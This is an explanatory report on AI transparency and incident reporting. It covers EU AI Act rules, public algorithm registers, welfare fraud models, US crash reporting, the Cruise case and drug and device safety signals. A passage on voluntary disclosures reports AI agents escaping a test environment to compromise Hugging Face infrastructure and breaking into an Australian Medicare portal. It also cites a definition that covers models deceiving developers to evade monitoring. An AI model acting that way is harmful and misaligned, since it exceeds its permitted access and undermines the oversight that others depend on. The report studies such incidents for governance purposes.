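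Consumer groups want the notices to describe how the deployer tests the system and to state whether it has done the impact assessment that Colorado's privacy law requires (EPIC, *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America*, 2026). In October EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility for harm. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. They were apparently still pending in late November, which leaves companies only weeks to prepare.

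### What Europeans will be told, and what will be published

The European Union's AI Act combines individual rights with assessments and a public register. Article 26 includes a general duty to tell people that they are subject to a listed high-risk system. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Member states may give workers stronger rights, according to the amended text published by Osborne Clarke.

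Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly affects her. Unlike in Colorado, she gets the explanation only if she asks. Data protection law already provides a similar right for fully automated decisions. In one case, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had led to the result, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough.

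Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, but they do not have to measure its error rates.

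| Information | Who receives it | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of use | The people affected | No |
| Explanation of a decision | The person who asks | No |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | The supervising authority | Only a summary, and only from public authorities |
| Provider's entry in the EU register | Everyone | Yes, including the instructions for use |
| Public authority's entry | Everyone | Yes |

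Register entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. For other systems, the most informative item may be the instructions for use, because they must state the system's accuracy and known limits. A journalist could read them without asking the company, though the published figures would come from the provider's tests, not from a particular bank's customers. A private bank would have to do an impact assessment for its loan system but would not have to publish even the summary.

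The 2026 amendments postponed the notices and impact assessments for these uses until December 2027. Article 86 and the registration duties are not in the postponed sections, but they, like the duty to report incidents, will probably have little effect before then.

### Public registers

Some governments publish lists of the AI systems they use. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard became mandatory for central government departments in 2024. The Dutch Algorithm Register opened in 2022 and was still largely voluntary two years later. American federal agencies, apart from defence and intelligence bodies, publish yearly inventories of their uses of AI.

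| | United Kingdom | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fields | Purpose, owner, role in the decision, human oversight, data, risks | Purpose, legal basis, data, human involvement, risk management | Purpose, output, stage of development, safeguards |
| Entries | 33 records in January 2025 | About 5% of central government's known AI systems in 2024 | More than 1,700 uses in 2024 |
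| Performance | A free-text field for model performance | No required field for error rates | Questions about testing, but no required error rates |

The British total comes from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which criticised the slow progress. The register has grown since, but outsiders cannot work out what share of tools is missing because there is no public count of those that belong in it.

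The Dutch share is known because the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI systems, found 433, and compared them with the register. For about a third of the systems already in use, the organisations did not know whether the systems performed as expected. A stricter publication rule would not have produced error rates for those systems, because nobody had the figures.

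The American inventory is longer, but GAO reported in 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies with inventories had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data. For systems that could affect people's rights or safety, the 2024 form included questions about impact assessments, testing and appeals. An agency could report that it had tested a system without publishing how often the system was wrong.

The registers do help people find out that a system exists, something that took researchers in New York hundreds of hours. A lawyer can use an entry to write a freedom of information request for the test results. But a welfare claimant who reads that a tool "supports caseworkers" and that "a human makes the final decision" cannot tell whether the tool wrongly flags people like her.

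### A welfare system whose results came out

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate for possible fraud or error. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described it in 2025, after the city gave them unusually full access to its work. The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, sex and age.

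In tests, the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, even though nationality had been left out, because other facts can correlate with it. The developers then changed the weight of different cases in the training data, and the gap largely disappeared in tests.

The city then tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications over three months in 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. Amsterdam abandoned the project after spending roughly €500,000 on it.

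The pilot was small. If the model flagged a tenth of the applications, the comparison between groups was based on about 160 people, and some of the reversal could have been due to chance. But even without a precise estimate, the city could see that its correction had not carried over to new applicants.

No applicant could have discovered this from her own case. A Dutch woman would have learned from a notice that the city used Smart Check, and might have learned from an explanation that her assets and earlier benefits had contributed to the flag, and both documents could have been accurate. A register entry written between the successful tests and the pilot could truthfully have reported that the developers had reduced the bias.

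Britain's Department for Work and Pensions disclosed much less about a model that flags claims for benefit advances. In 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom of information law to obtain the department's fairness analysis, which the Guardian reported. The analysis found significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department blacked out the details of which groups fared worse, arguing that they could help fraudsters, and said that staff still made the final decisions.

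Publishing the exact score that triggers an investigation could help people avoid one. The false positive rate for disabled claimants would probably be much less useful to a fraudster, since few people can change traits such as age or nationality to look less suspicious. Colorado's exclusion for fraud prevention does not distinguish between these two kinds of information, so an agency there could argue that it does not have to give claimants a notice or an explanation when a similar model flags them.

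## Mandatory reports of incidents after deployment

A law on incident reports has to settle which events count, who reports them and how fast, what the report contains, who receives it and how much of it the public can read. Europe and the United States differ most on which events count. *Article 73* of the EU's AI Act requires a company to judge whether its system caused serious harm. For automated vehicles in the United States, the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, mainly requires the company to check whether the system was switched on.

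| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | American crash order |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Serious harm that a high-risk system caused or probably caused | Crash of a set severity, with the system in use within 30 seconds of it |
| Reporter | Provider, alerted by the deployer | Manufacturers, developers and operators named in the order |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 5 days, or monthly for less severe crashes |
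| Contents | Template, apparently still in draft | Standard form, including a narrative |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | NHTSA |
| Published | No requirement in the Article | Most fields, monthly |

### What Europe counts as serious

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague or undefined, according to DLA Piper (2025).

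The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* explains some of the terms in the reporting rules. A misclassification, a large drop in accuracy or a temporary outage can be an incident or malfunction. Harm to health is serious if, for example, it puts someone in hospital or prolongs their stay. Harm is indirect if it results from a person acting on the system's mistake, as when a doctor misses an illness because the software rated the patient low-risk.

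The draft's test of causation is whether the harm would probably not have happened without the fault. This test works badly for faults that only raise a risk. Suppose a system that ranks emergency calls puts 20 heart attacks too low in the queue, and all 20 patients die. If a prompt ambulance would have saved 30% of them, the system caused about six deaths. But each patient, taken alone, would probably have died anyway, so a provider that reviewed the cases one at a time could conclude that it had nothing to report. The Act is stricter about deaths than the draft's test suggests, because it requires a report as soon as the provider suspects a causal link. The final guidance should probably require providers to review similar cases together.

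A provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if somebody has died. The limit is two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure and for "widespread infringements", which harm people's shared interests in several member states. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

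A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's duties, including reporting the incident.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. During the investigation, it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes. The draft's examples of such changes include updating the software of the parts involved, overwriting training data and modifying logs. This rule matters more for software than for most products because fixing a fault may also erase the only version that showed it.

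The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also tell the bodies that protect those rights. The Article does not require anyone to tell other deployers or the public, so another bank using the same loan system might not learn of the incident.

### One wrongful refusal, or 200

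Wrongful decisions are hard to fit into this scheme, as the case of the self-employed carpenter whose bank underestimated her income shows. The draft's examples of indirect harm include a case similar to hers, in which a loan is refused after a credit scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable. But a refusal still has to fall under one of the four kinds of harm. The carpenter was not injured and lost no property, so hers could only count as an infringement of fundamental rights. The draft limits reports of these to infringements that interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale", so one refusal would not qualify.

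The 200 refusals of people with irregular pay are more likely to qualify for reporting, but they probably do not qualify either. The draft's examples are a credit system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods or with names from a certain region, a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different backgrounds. Irregular pay is not a protected characteristic, but the bank might have to report the refusals if most of the 200 people were, say, migrants. The malfunction itself does not require a separate report under the AI Act, because financial firms already report major technical incidents under another EU law, and in such cases the Act adds only reports about fundamental rights.

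The limit to large-scale infringements has the sensible purpose of stopping minor cases from flooding the authorities, but every large-scale error first appears as single cases. A provider could log each disputed decision and report when the log shows a pattern, although under the draft's reading nobody outside the company would see the log until then.

Providers also have less to report if they make vague claims in their technical documentation. Under the draft, a system malfunctions if it does not work as intended or falls short of the performance stated in that documentation. If a provider states that income estimates will be within 10% for nearly all applicants, an estimate of $1,900 for somebody who earns $3,100 suggests a malfunction. If it states only an average error, one bad estimate is consistent with the stated performance.

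The deadline starts when the company becomes aware of an incident, and a bank that never compares groups will not become aware of bias that is visible only in statistics. The Act's new legal basis for using sensitive data in bias checks does not oblige deployers to carry out such checks. The duty would work much better where somebody has already run a test. British police chiefs knew about the bias in their face search for more than a year before the data protection regulator did. Under a rule like Article 73, the regulator could have known within about two weeks, provided that a laboratory result counts as an incident. The draft's biometric example suggests that it might, but a lawyer could argue that a test on volunteers shows a risk and not an infringement.

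A numerical trigger for reporting would leave less room for argument. The law could require a report whenever one group's error rate is at least double another's and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It would also have to require companies to test for such differences, or they could avoid reporting by not testing, as some employers in New York may be doing.

### Whether the European duty applies yet

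The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, but the Commission had apparently not published it by early December. The draft is unfinished. For instance, it has only an ellipsis in brackets where it should give an example of a reportable incident with a medical device.

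The postponement of the main high-risk rules did not apply to Article 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus* concludes that reporting became compulsory on 2 August 2026 even for AI in regulated products, earlier than planned.

That reading is reasonable on paper, but the duty probably has almost no effect for now, because the exemption for older systems covers everything on the market today. The deployer's duty to inform the provider has also been postponed, so even a provider that had to report would depend on customers who have no duty under the Act to tell it anything.

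Some systems will stay largely outside Article 73 after 2028. For medical devices, including the sepsis alert, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and deaths are reported to the device regulators under their own rules. Cars are excluded altogether because they have separate safety laws.

### Thirty seconds before a crash

The 2021 American crash order covers automated driving systems, which are meant to drive without a driver's help, and "Level 2" assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. A company named in the order must report certain crashes if the system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the impact.

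| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user struck | Report | Report |
| Vehicle towed away | Report | No report on this ground |
| Property damage above a threshold | Report | No report on this ground |

The 30-second window stops a company from leaving out a crash because the software handed control back to the driver just before impact. It also covers crashes that the system had nothing to do with, such as a car being rear-ended at a red light. NHTSA accepts these irrelevant reports so that the rule leaves little to the company's judgement. The company must report even if it has not verified the information or disagrees with it, and NHTSA's engineers can work out the cause later.

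NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most severe crashes, and they report lesser crashes monthly. They no longer have to report crashes that cause only minor damage. Usually only one company reports each crash, and it sends an update only if it learns something new.

A company also no longer has to file a monthly report when it has no crashes to declare. This saves paperwork, but a missing report could now mean that there were no crashes, that the company did not hear of any, or that it broke the rules.

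A company's duty to report a crash begins when it receives "notice" of the crash, but it may not hear of one, because many privately owned cars with Level 2 assistance send the manufacturer little or no crash data. Consumer Reports (2026) describes two fatal crashes of cars using Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when federal investigators called. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not set up that collection to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants any manufacturer that is technically able to monitor its vehicles to have a duty to identify crashes, so that manufacturers would no longer benefit from not looking for them. It also supports NHTSA's proposal to keep collecting the reports for another three years.

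NHTSA publishes the reports as data files, but companies can ask it to withhold three fields as confidential: the version of the automation feature, whether the vehicle was in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. NHTSA keeps the information secret while its chief counsel considers the request. Readers most need these fields to describe an error mode. Without them, the public may learn, for example, that a car hit a cyclist in Phoenix in July, but not that version 12 fails to detect cyclists at dusk. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets but argues that the narrative of a crash on a public road rarely is.

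### Why the counts cannot rank companies

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive, so the crash reports alone can't be used to compare companies' crash rates. If one company reports 40 crashes after driving 20 million miles and another reports 10 after driving one million, the first had two crashes per million miles and the second had ten.

Even the rates would allow only a rough comparison. With only ten crashes, the second company's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per million miles. Its cars may also drive in dense city traffic while the first company's cars use quiet suburban roads.

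For Level 2 assistance, the counts partly measure how much each manufacturer knows about its cars' crashes. If two manufacturers' systems are each in use during 100 serious crashes, and one manufacturer receives data from 95 of the cars while the other hears about 30 from customers, the better-informed manufacturer looks three times as dangerous. NHTSA warns readers about this. Requiring mileage by city and software version would solve part of the problem, and companies that run their own fleets certainly have the figures. A hospital's incident reports need a similar denominator, the number of patients the system assessed.

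### From reports to a recall

Crash counts are still useful to investigators looking for repeated problems. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, after collecting 22 reports of collisions and odd driving. Some were filed under the crash order, and others came from public sources such as videos. Several of the taxis drove into gates, chains and similar barriers that a competent driver would have seen.

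None of these collisions was serious, and any one of them could have been dismissed as chance. Together they suggested that the vehicles had a systematic problem detecting or avoiding thin and partly movable barriers. Waymo corrected the software in late 2024. In May 2025 it filed a formal recall covering 1,212 vehicles, though a software recall does not require anyone to return a car. NHTSA closed the investigation that July.

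At least seven such collisions happened between December 2022 and April 2024, so the reports did not lead to quick action, but they gave NHTSA enough similar cases to demand an explanation. A gentle bump against a chain might not reach the damage threshold that NHTSA introduced in June 2025, so the next fault of this kind could take longer to find.

The order also doesn't cover dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In autumn 2025, a video showed a Waymo taxi driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and the school district in Austin found 19 similar violations by Waymo vehicles. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December. The vehicles hadn't hit any children, so the order required no report, and the evidence came from a bystander and from cameras on the buses.

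### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Then it started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next day, when the company briefed officials and sent NHTSA its written report. The report described the impact but left out the dragging. In several meetings, the staff played a video without mentioning what it showed after the first stop. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that the staff had meant officials to see what happened from the video itself, although a poor internet connection probably prevented some of them from seeing it properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended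 Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

The report left out the most useful information. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it pulled over, as it was programmed to do. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November to change this behavior. An engineer who read only about the initial impact would have concluded that another driver caused the accident and that the taxi could hardly have avoided it.

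| Authority | Result |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 fine and an admission that Cruise had filed a false report |

The penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. The suspension did the company far more harm, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Other companies may have learned that concealment is expensive only if someone discovers it.

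Officials found out about Cruise because the crash happened in a public street, emergency crews attended and there was a video. An error in a bank's loan system would have no outside witnesses, so to check the bank's report, a regulator would need to get the original logs and compare a random sample of them with it.

### Incidents that companies publish by choice

AI developers have also started to publish reports of incidents involving agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In a widely reported incident in July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. OpenAI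 disclosed that incident to the public and to the EU's AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026).

Such publications give outsiders details that they could hardly get otherwise. But the company chooses the cases, the wording and the date. The 19 cases do not show how many others there were or how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. Publishing them also puts OpenAI at a disadvantage to a competitor that publishes nothing, since readers may take the longer list as a sign of worse products.

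When companies choose when to report an incident, governments can learn of it months late. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, the organisation responsible for the portal could not look for the same weakness elsewhere or decide whether to warn patients.

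Laws on advanced AI models would not necessarily have forced an earlier report. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the definition: loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, while a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a health portal and hurts nobody would probably meet neither condition.

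In the EU, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Under the Commission's template for these reports, filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may make lawyers less reluctant to file, but the duty has not given the Commission complete information about incidents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected.

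### Databases built from news reports

Several organisations collect AI incidents but have no power to demand reports. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and includes alleged harms and near misses. The OECD's monitor searches reputable news media. The OECD defines an incident as an event that caused actual harm, and classes potential harm as a "hazard". The same event can therefore be an incident in one collection and absent from another.

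They also disagree about how to count. If the bank's system wrongly refuses 200 people, a database could record one incident or 200. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems. A yearly total may therefore rise because the counting rules changed, more journalists covered the subject, or more harm occurred.

The incidents in a collection depend heavily on who discloses them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) started with 602 candidate events from 17 kinds of source, including news reports, security advisories and court records. Merging duplicates left 487 records, of which 184 (38%) involved actual harm.

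| How the event came to light | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported responsibly to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If security researchers had reported twice as many flaws, with the same share involving harm, the overall share of records showing harm would be 27% instead of 38%, though no agent would be safer. In the registry's main group of records, 54% of those on fully autonomous agents show harm, compared with 8% of those on assistants. The autonomous agents' records include far more failures in real use and fewer demonstrations, so this gap is weaker evidence against autonomy than it looks. Kumar and colleagues warn against using either figure as a measure of risk.

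Overlap between databases cannot show how many events they all miss, because estimating that number requires the databases to be independent. If two independent collections found 100 and 80 events, with 40 in common, a statistician could estimate the total at 100 × 80 / 40, or 200. Databases compiled from the same newspapers tend to find the same events, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, and an event that nobody disclosed has no chance of appearing in any of them.

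Errors in high-stakes decisions are especially likely to go unrecorded. The registry deliberately excludes bias audits and conventional software that ranks people or determines their eligibility, so it would omit the loan system. A general database would accept the loan system, but first somebody would have to notice the pattern, connect it to the software and tell a journalist. Amsterdam's welfare model became public because the city let reporters examine it, but the hospital's missed sepsis cases would probably never reach a newspaper.

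People still need to report incidents even when companies monitor their own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were technical failures at companies with engineers on duty. A biased loan decision doesn't trigger an alarm, so the share of such errors that people have to notice themselves is probably higher.

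## How medicines regulators find harm in pooled reports, and how AI devices compare

Drug regulators also depend on somebody noticing harm and reporting it. They pool the reports in large databases, where a reaction that looks like bad luck to one doctor can be part of a pattern. The United States runs a similar system for medical devices, including those that use AI, so researchers could check how well pooling reports works for software.

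### From an itch to a warning

Millions of people take the antihistamine cetirizine, often sold as Zyrtec, for allergies. The FDA approved it in December 1995 and has allowed sales without a prescription since November 2007. Some people who took it every day for months or years began to itch unbearably a few days after they stopped. Patients first drew attention to this on forums and blogs, according to the case report *Rebound Pruritus and Urticaria Post-discontinuation of Chronic Cetirizine Use*.

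A single complaint of this kind is weak evidence. Itching is common, and a person who has just stopped taking an allergy drug will naturally blame the allergy. If she starts taking it again, the itching usually stops, which seems to confirm that she needed the drug.

A patient or doctor can report a suspected side effect to the FDA or to the manufacturer, which must forward it to the FDA. The FDA codes reports with standard terms from a medical dictionary called MedDRA, so a computer can count a "maddening itch" and an "unbearable itch" as the same thing. Coding also loses detail. To find people who itched after stopping cetirizine, FDA staff searched under itching, hives, drug dependence, withdrawal syndrome and other terms, and then had to pick out the relevant cases.

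The Dutch drug safety centre published an early warning, *Unbearable Pruritus After Withdrawal of (Levo)cetirizine* (Ekhart, van der Horst and van Hunsel, 2016). It described 12 patients who had tried several times to stop taking cetirizine or its close relative levocetirizine but could not because of the itching. On a standard questionnaire for judging whether a drug caused a reaction, the link scored no higher than "possible" in any of the 12 cases.

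FDA staff searched the American database up to 24 April 2017 and found 146 cases. Of these patients, 55 had restarted the drug and stopped again, and the itching came back in 54. The FDA (2025) then reviewed reports from 25 April 2017 to July 2023 and found another 209 cases, 87% of them from people who had taken the drugs. The itching had always begun within five days of stopping, and it returned in 92 of the 93 people who reported restarting and stopping again. People whose itching came back had more reason to report it, so the true share is probably lower. But an allergy is unlikely to keep returning on this timetable. The FDA concluded that the evidence supported a causal link, although it did not know the mechanism.

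On 16 May 2025 the FDA announced a new warning, more than 29 years after it approved the drug and eight and a half years after the Dutch article. It changed the information for the prescription versions and said it would ask manufacturers to add a warning to the over-the-counter packages that most people buy. The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health website, had checked those packages and found no such warning. If a drug causes more serious harm, a regulator can restrict its use or take it off the market.

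### Finding a signal among millions of reports

The FDA has been processing about 6 million reports a year on all the products it regulates, far too many for staff to find patterns by reading. Staff instead use statistics to find signals, which are patterns in pooled reports suggesting that a product causes a previously unknown harm.

A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a reaction with the share for all other drugs. Suppose a database contains these reports:

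| | Mention the reaction | Do not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 (*a*) | 980 (*b*) | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 200 (*c*) | 99,800 (*d*) | 100,000 |

The ratio is:

[*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = (20 / 1,000) / (200 / 100,000) = 0.02 / 0.002 = 10

If the drug were unrelated to the reaction, and people reported all drugs in the same way, about 2 of its 1,000 reports would mention the reaction instead of 20. In 2001, Stephen Evans and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb for flagging a drug and a reaction for attention: there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and a statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation.

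The table leaves out everyone who took the drug without trouble, so the 1,000 reports could come from 10,000 users or 10 million. A ratio of 10 therefore does not mean that the drug makes the reaction ten times as likely. The ratio can also change while the risk stays the same. If a newspaper article about headaches prompts 1,000 more reports on the drug, none of which mention the reaction, the ratio falls to 5. If the article is about the reaction and prompts 20 more reports of it, the ratio rises to almost 20.

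A closely related measure, the reporting odds ratio, is (*a* × *d*) / (*b* × *c*), which is 10.2 in the example above. *High‐risks drug adverse events associated with Cetirizine and Loratadine* gives a ratio of 15.5 for cetirizine and "withdrawal syndrome", based on 828 reports. For loratadine, another antihistamine, the ratio for "drug ineffective" is 10.2. Loratadine may work less well than other drugs, or its users may have few other problems to report, which would make the same number of complaints about ineffectiveness a larger share of the total.

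A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate. Investigators check the individual reports for the timing, other possible causes and what happened when patients took the drug again. For cetirizine, those details were much better evidence than any ratio.

### The reports that never arrive

Most side effects are never reported to a regulator. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that compared the reports people sent in with the reactions researchers found by other means, such as closely monitoring patients. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported.

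At that rate, the FDA's 209 cases would represent about 3,500. But people may be much less likely to report itching that starts after they stop taking a tablet they bought in a shop. If only one in 1,000 reported it, the true number would be 209,000. The FDA calls the reaction rare because it received few reports on drugs with over-the-counter sales of more than 60 million packages a year. It also says it cannot determine how likely the reaction is, which is the safer conclusion.

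Missing reports need not distort the proportional reporting ratio if people underreport all drugs and reactions to the same degree. If 94% of the reports are missing from each cell of the table, both shares are unchanged and the ratio stays at 10. The ratio becomes misleading when people report some reactions more readily than others, and it cannot be used to detect a reaction that nobody connects with the drug.

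Regulators compensate in several ways. In the United States, drug companies must report serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days and summarize the rest periodically. In the European Union, they must send reports of serious reactions to EudraVigilance, the EU's drug safety database, within 15 days and other reports within 90. A company can report only what it has heard about, so the FDA can also require it to run a follow-up study.

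Health records and insurance claims also cover people who took a drug and came to no harm. The FDA searches such data through a network called Sentinel. Suppose records show that 100,000 people stopped a drug after long use and 500 of them saw a doctor about itching within a week, compared with 50 of 100,000 similar people who stopped a different drug. The regulator could then state the risk as about 0.5% for the first drug and 0.05% for the second. This would probably work badly for cetirizine, because medical records usually don't show which tablets people buy in a shop.

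On 11 March 2026, the US FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single system to replace seven older databases and publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. The device database, MAUDE, was due to move by the end of May, and the industry website MedDeviceGuide reports that it has moved, with more than 16 million reports. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the new system gives access to events dating back to 1986, while MAUDE's public search covered about ten years. The law firm also notes that reporting duties have not changed, so the reports are easier for outsiders to search but not necessarily more complete.

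Europe is further behind on devices. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, published in February 2026, states that the incident-reporting part of EUDAMED, the EU's device database, was not yet in operation.

### What the device reports contain

American manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have contributed to, and malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. They normally have 30 days. Hospitals also have reporting duties, but reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients.

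Three groups of researchers have searched the database for devices that use AI.

| Devices searched for | Reports found | Malfunctions | Injuries | Deaths | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning devices, reports from 2015 to October 2021 | 266 | 238 | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| 823 devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 | 943 | 857 | 84 | 2 | 0 |
| 691 devices cleared from 1995 to July 2023 | 489 | 458 | 30 | 1 | 0 |

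The totals differ partly because nobody has a reliable list of AI devices. The 2023 analysis that found 266 reports included only devices confirmed to use machine learning. It excluded blood glucose meters because their approval documents showed no sign of it. In the group of 943 reports, 275 concern a glucose monitoring product.

Two of the researchers on the 2023 study read each of the 266 reports and classified what had gone wrong. A single mammography device accounted for 184 of them. Most of the problems were mechanical, involving moving parts, broken components or scans that stopped halfway, and only 25 reports (9%) mainly concerned an error by the algorithm. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports, while hospitals and other facilities filed only 11. In the cetirizine cases, by contrast, people who took the drug supplied most of the evidence.

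User mistakes caused 18 of the 266 reports. Patients were harmed in ten of these cases (56%), compared with 13% of the cases in which the device was at fault. Five reports involved people who used a home heart monitor during a heart attack and were shown a normal rhythm. The monitor checks for irregular rhythms and cannot detect heart attacks, and at least one person delayed seeking help because of the result. The manufacturer attributed these cases to user error, which was correct according to the instructions but did not protect later customers from making the same mistake.

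In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compiled the 943 reports on the roughly 950 AI devices listed by the FDA. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and the glucose monitor, account for 63% of the reports. Babic and colleagues attribute over 98% to fewer than five devices, but in their own breakdown the four most reported types of device account for only 82%. Either way, the database contains very little about most AI devices.

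The reports also lack basic facts. None includes the location of the event, 32% have no date, and 73% do not show whether a health professional made the report, compared with 43% for devices in general. Both reports classified as deaths describe people who used the glucose monitor and apparently died of something else. A remote patient-monitoring system has only two reports, both filed as malfunctions, but in both it failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. A regulator who ranked devices by the number of reports or deaths would look at the glucose monitor first.

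In the collection covering the most years, 36 of the 691 devices (5.2%) had any adverse event reports. The other 655 may be safe or little used, or nobody may have reported their faults. Recalls suggest that a lack of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe. Companies had recalled 40 of the 691 devices a total of 113 times, mostly because of software, and 26 of those 40 had no adverse event reports.

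In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found much the same after adding safety notices from 18 European countries. Of 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither the American reports nor the European notices. Manufacturers may have found these faults through their own checks, or the reports may use product names that the researchers could not match. Either way, someone watching the public reports would have had no warning of about half the recalls.

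### A hundred reports about one surgical system

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about it in its first three years or so on the market. The company selling it added machine learning in 2021, and the FDA has received at least 100 reports since. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes alleged injuries to at least ten people, including two who had strokes after damage to a major artery.

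Both stroke patients have sued, claiming that the AI contributed to their injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection. It says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong.

The reports cannot settle the dispute. Their number rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, roughly nine times as many. If surgeons also performed about nine times as many operations with the system, the rate per operation did not change. If the number of operations stayed the same, the increase would be alarming, though publicity or more careful reporting could explain some of it. The company could narrow the possibilities by publishing the number of operations performed with each version of the software.

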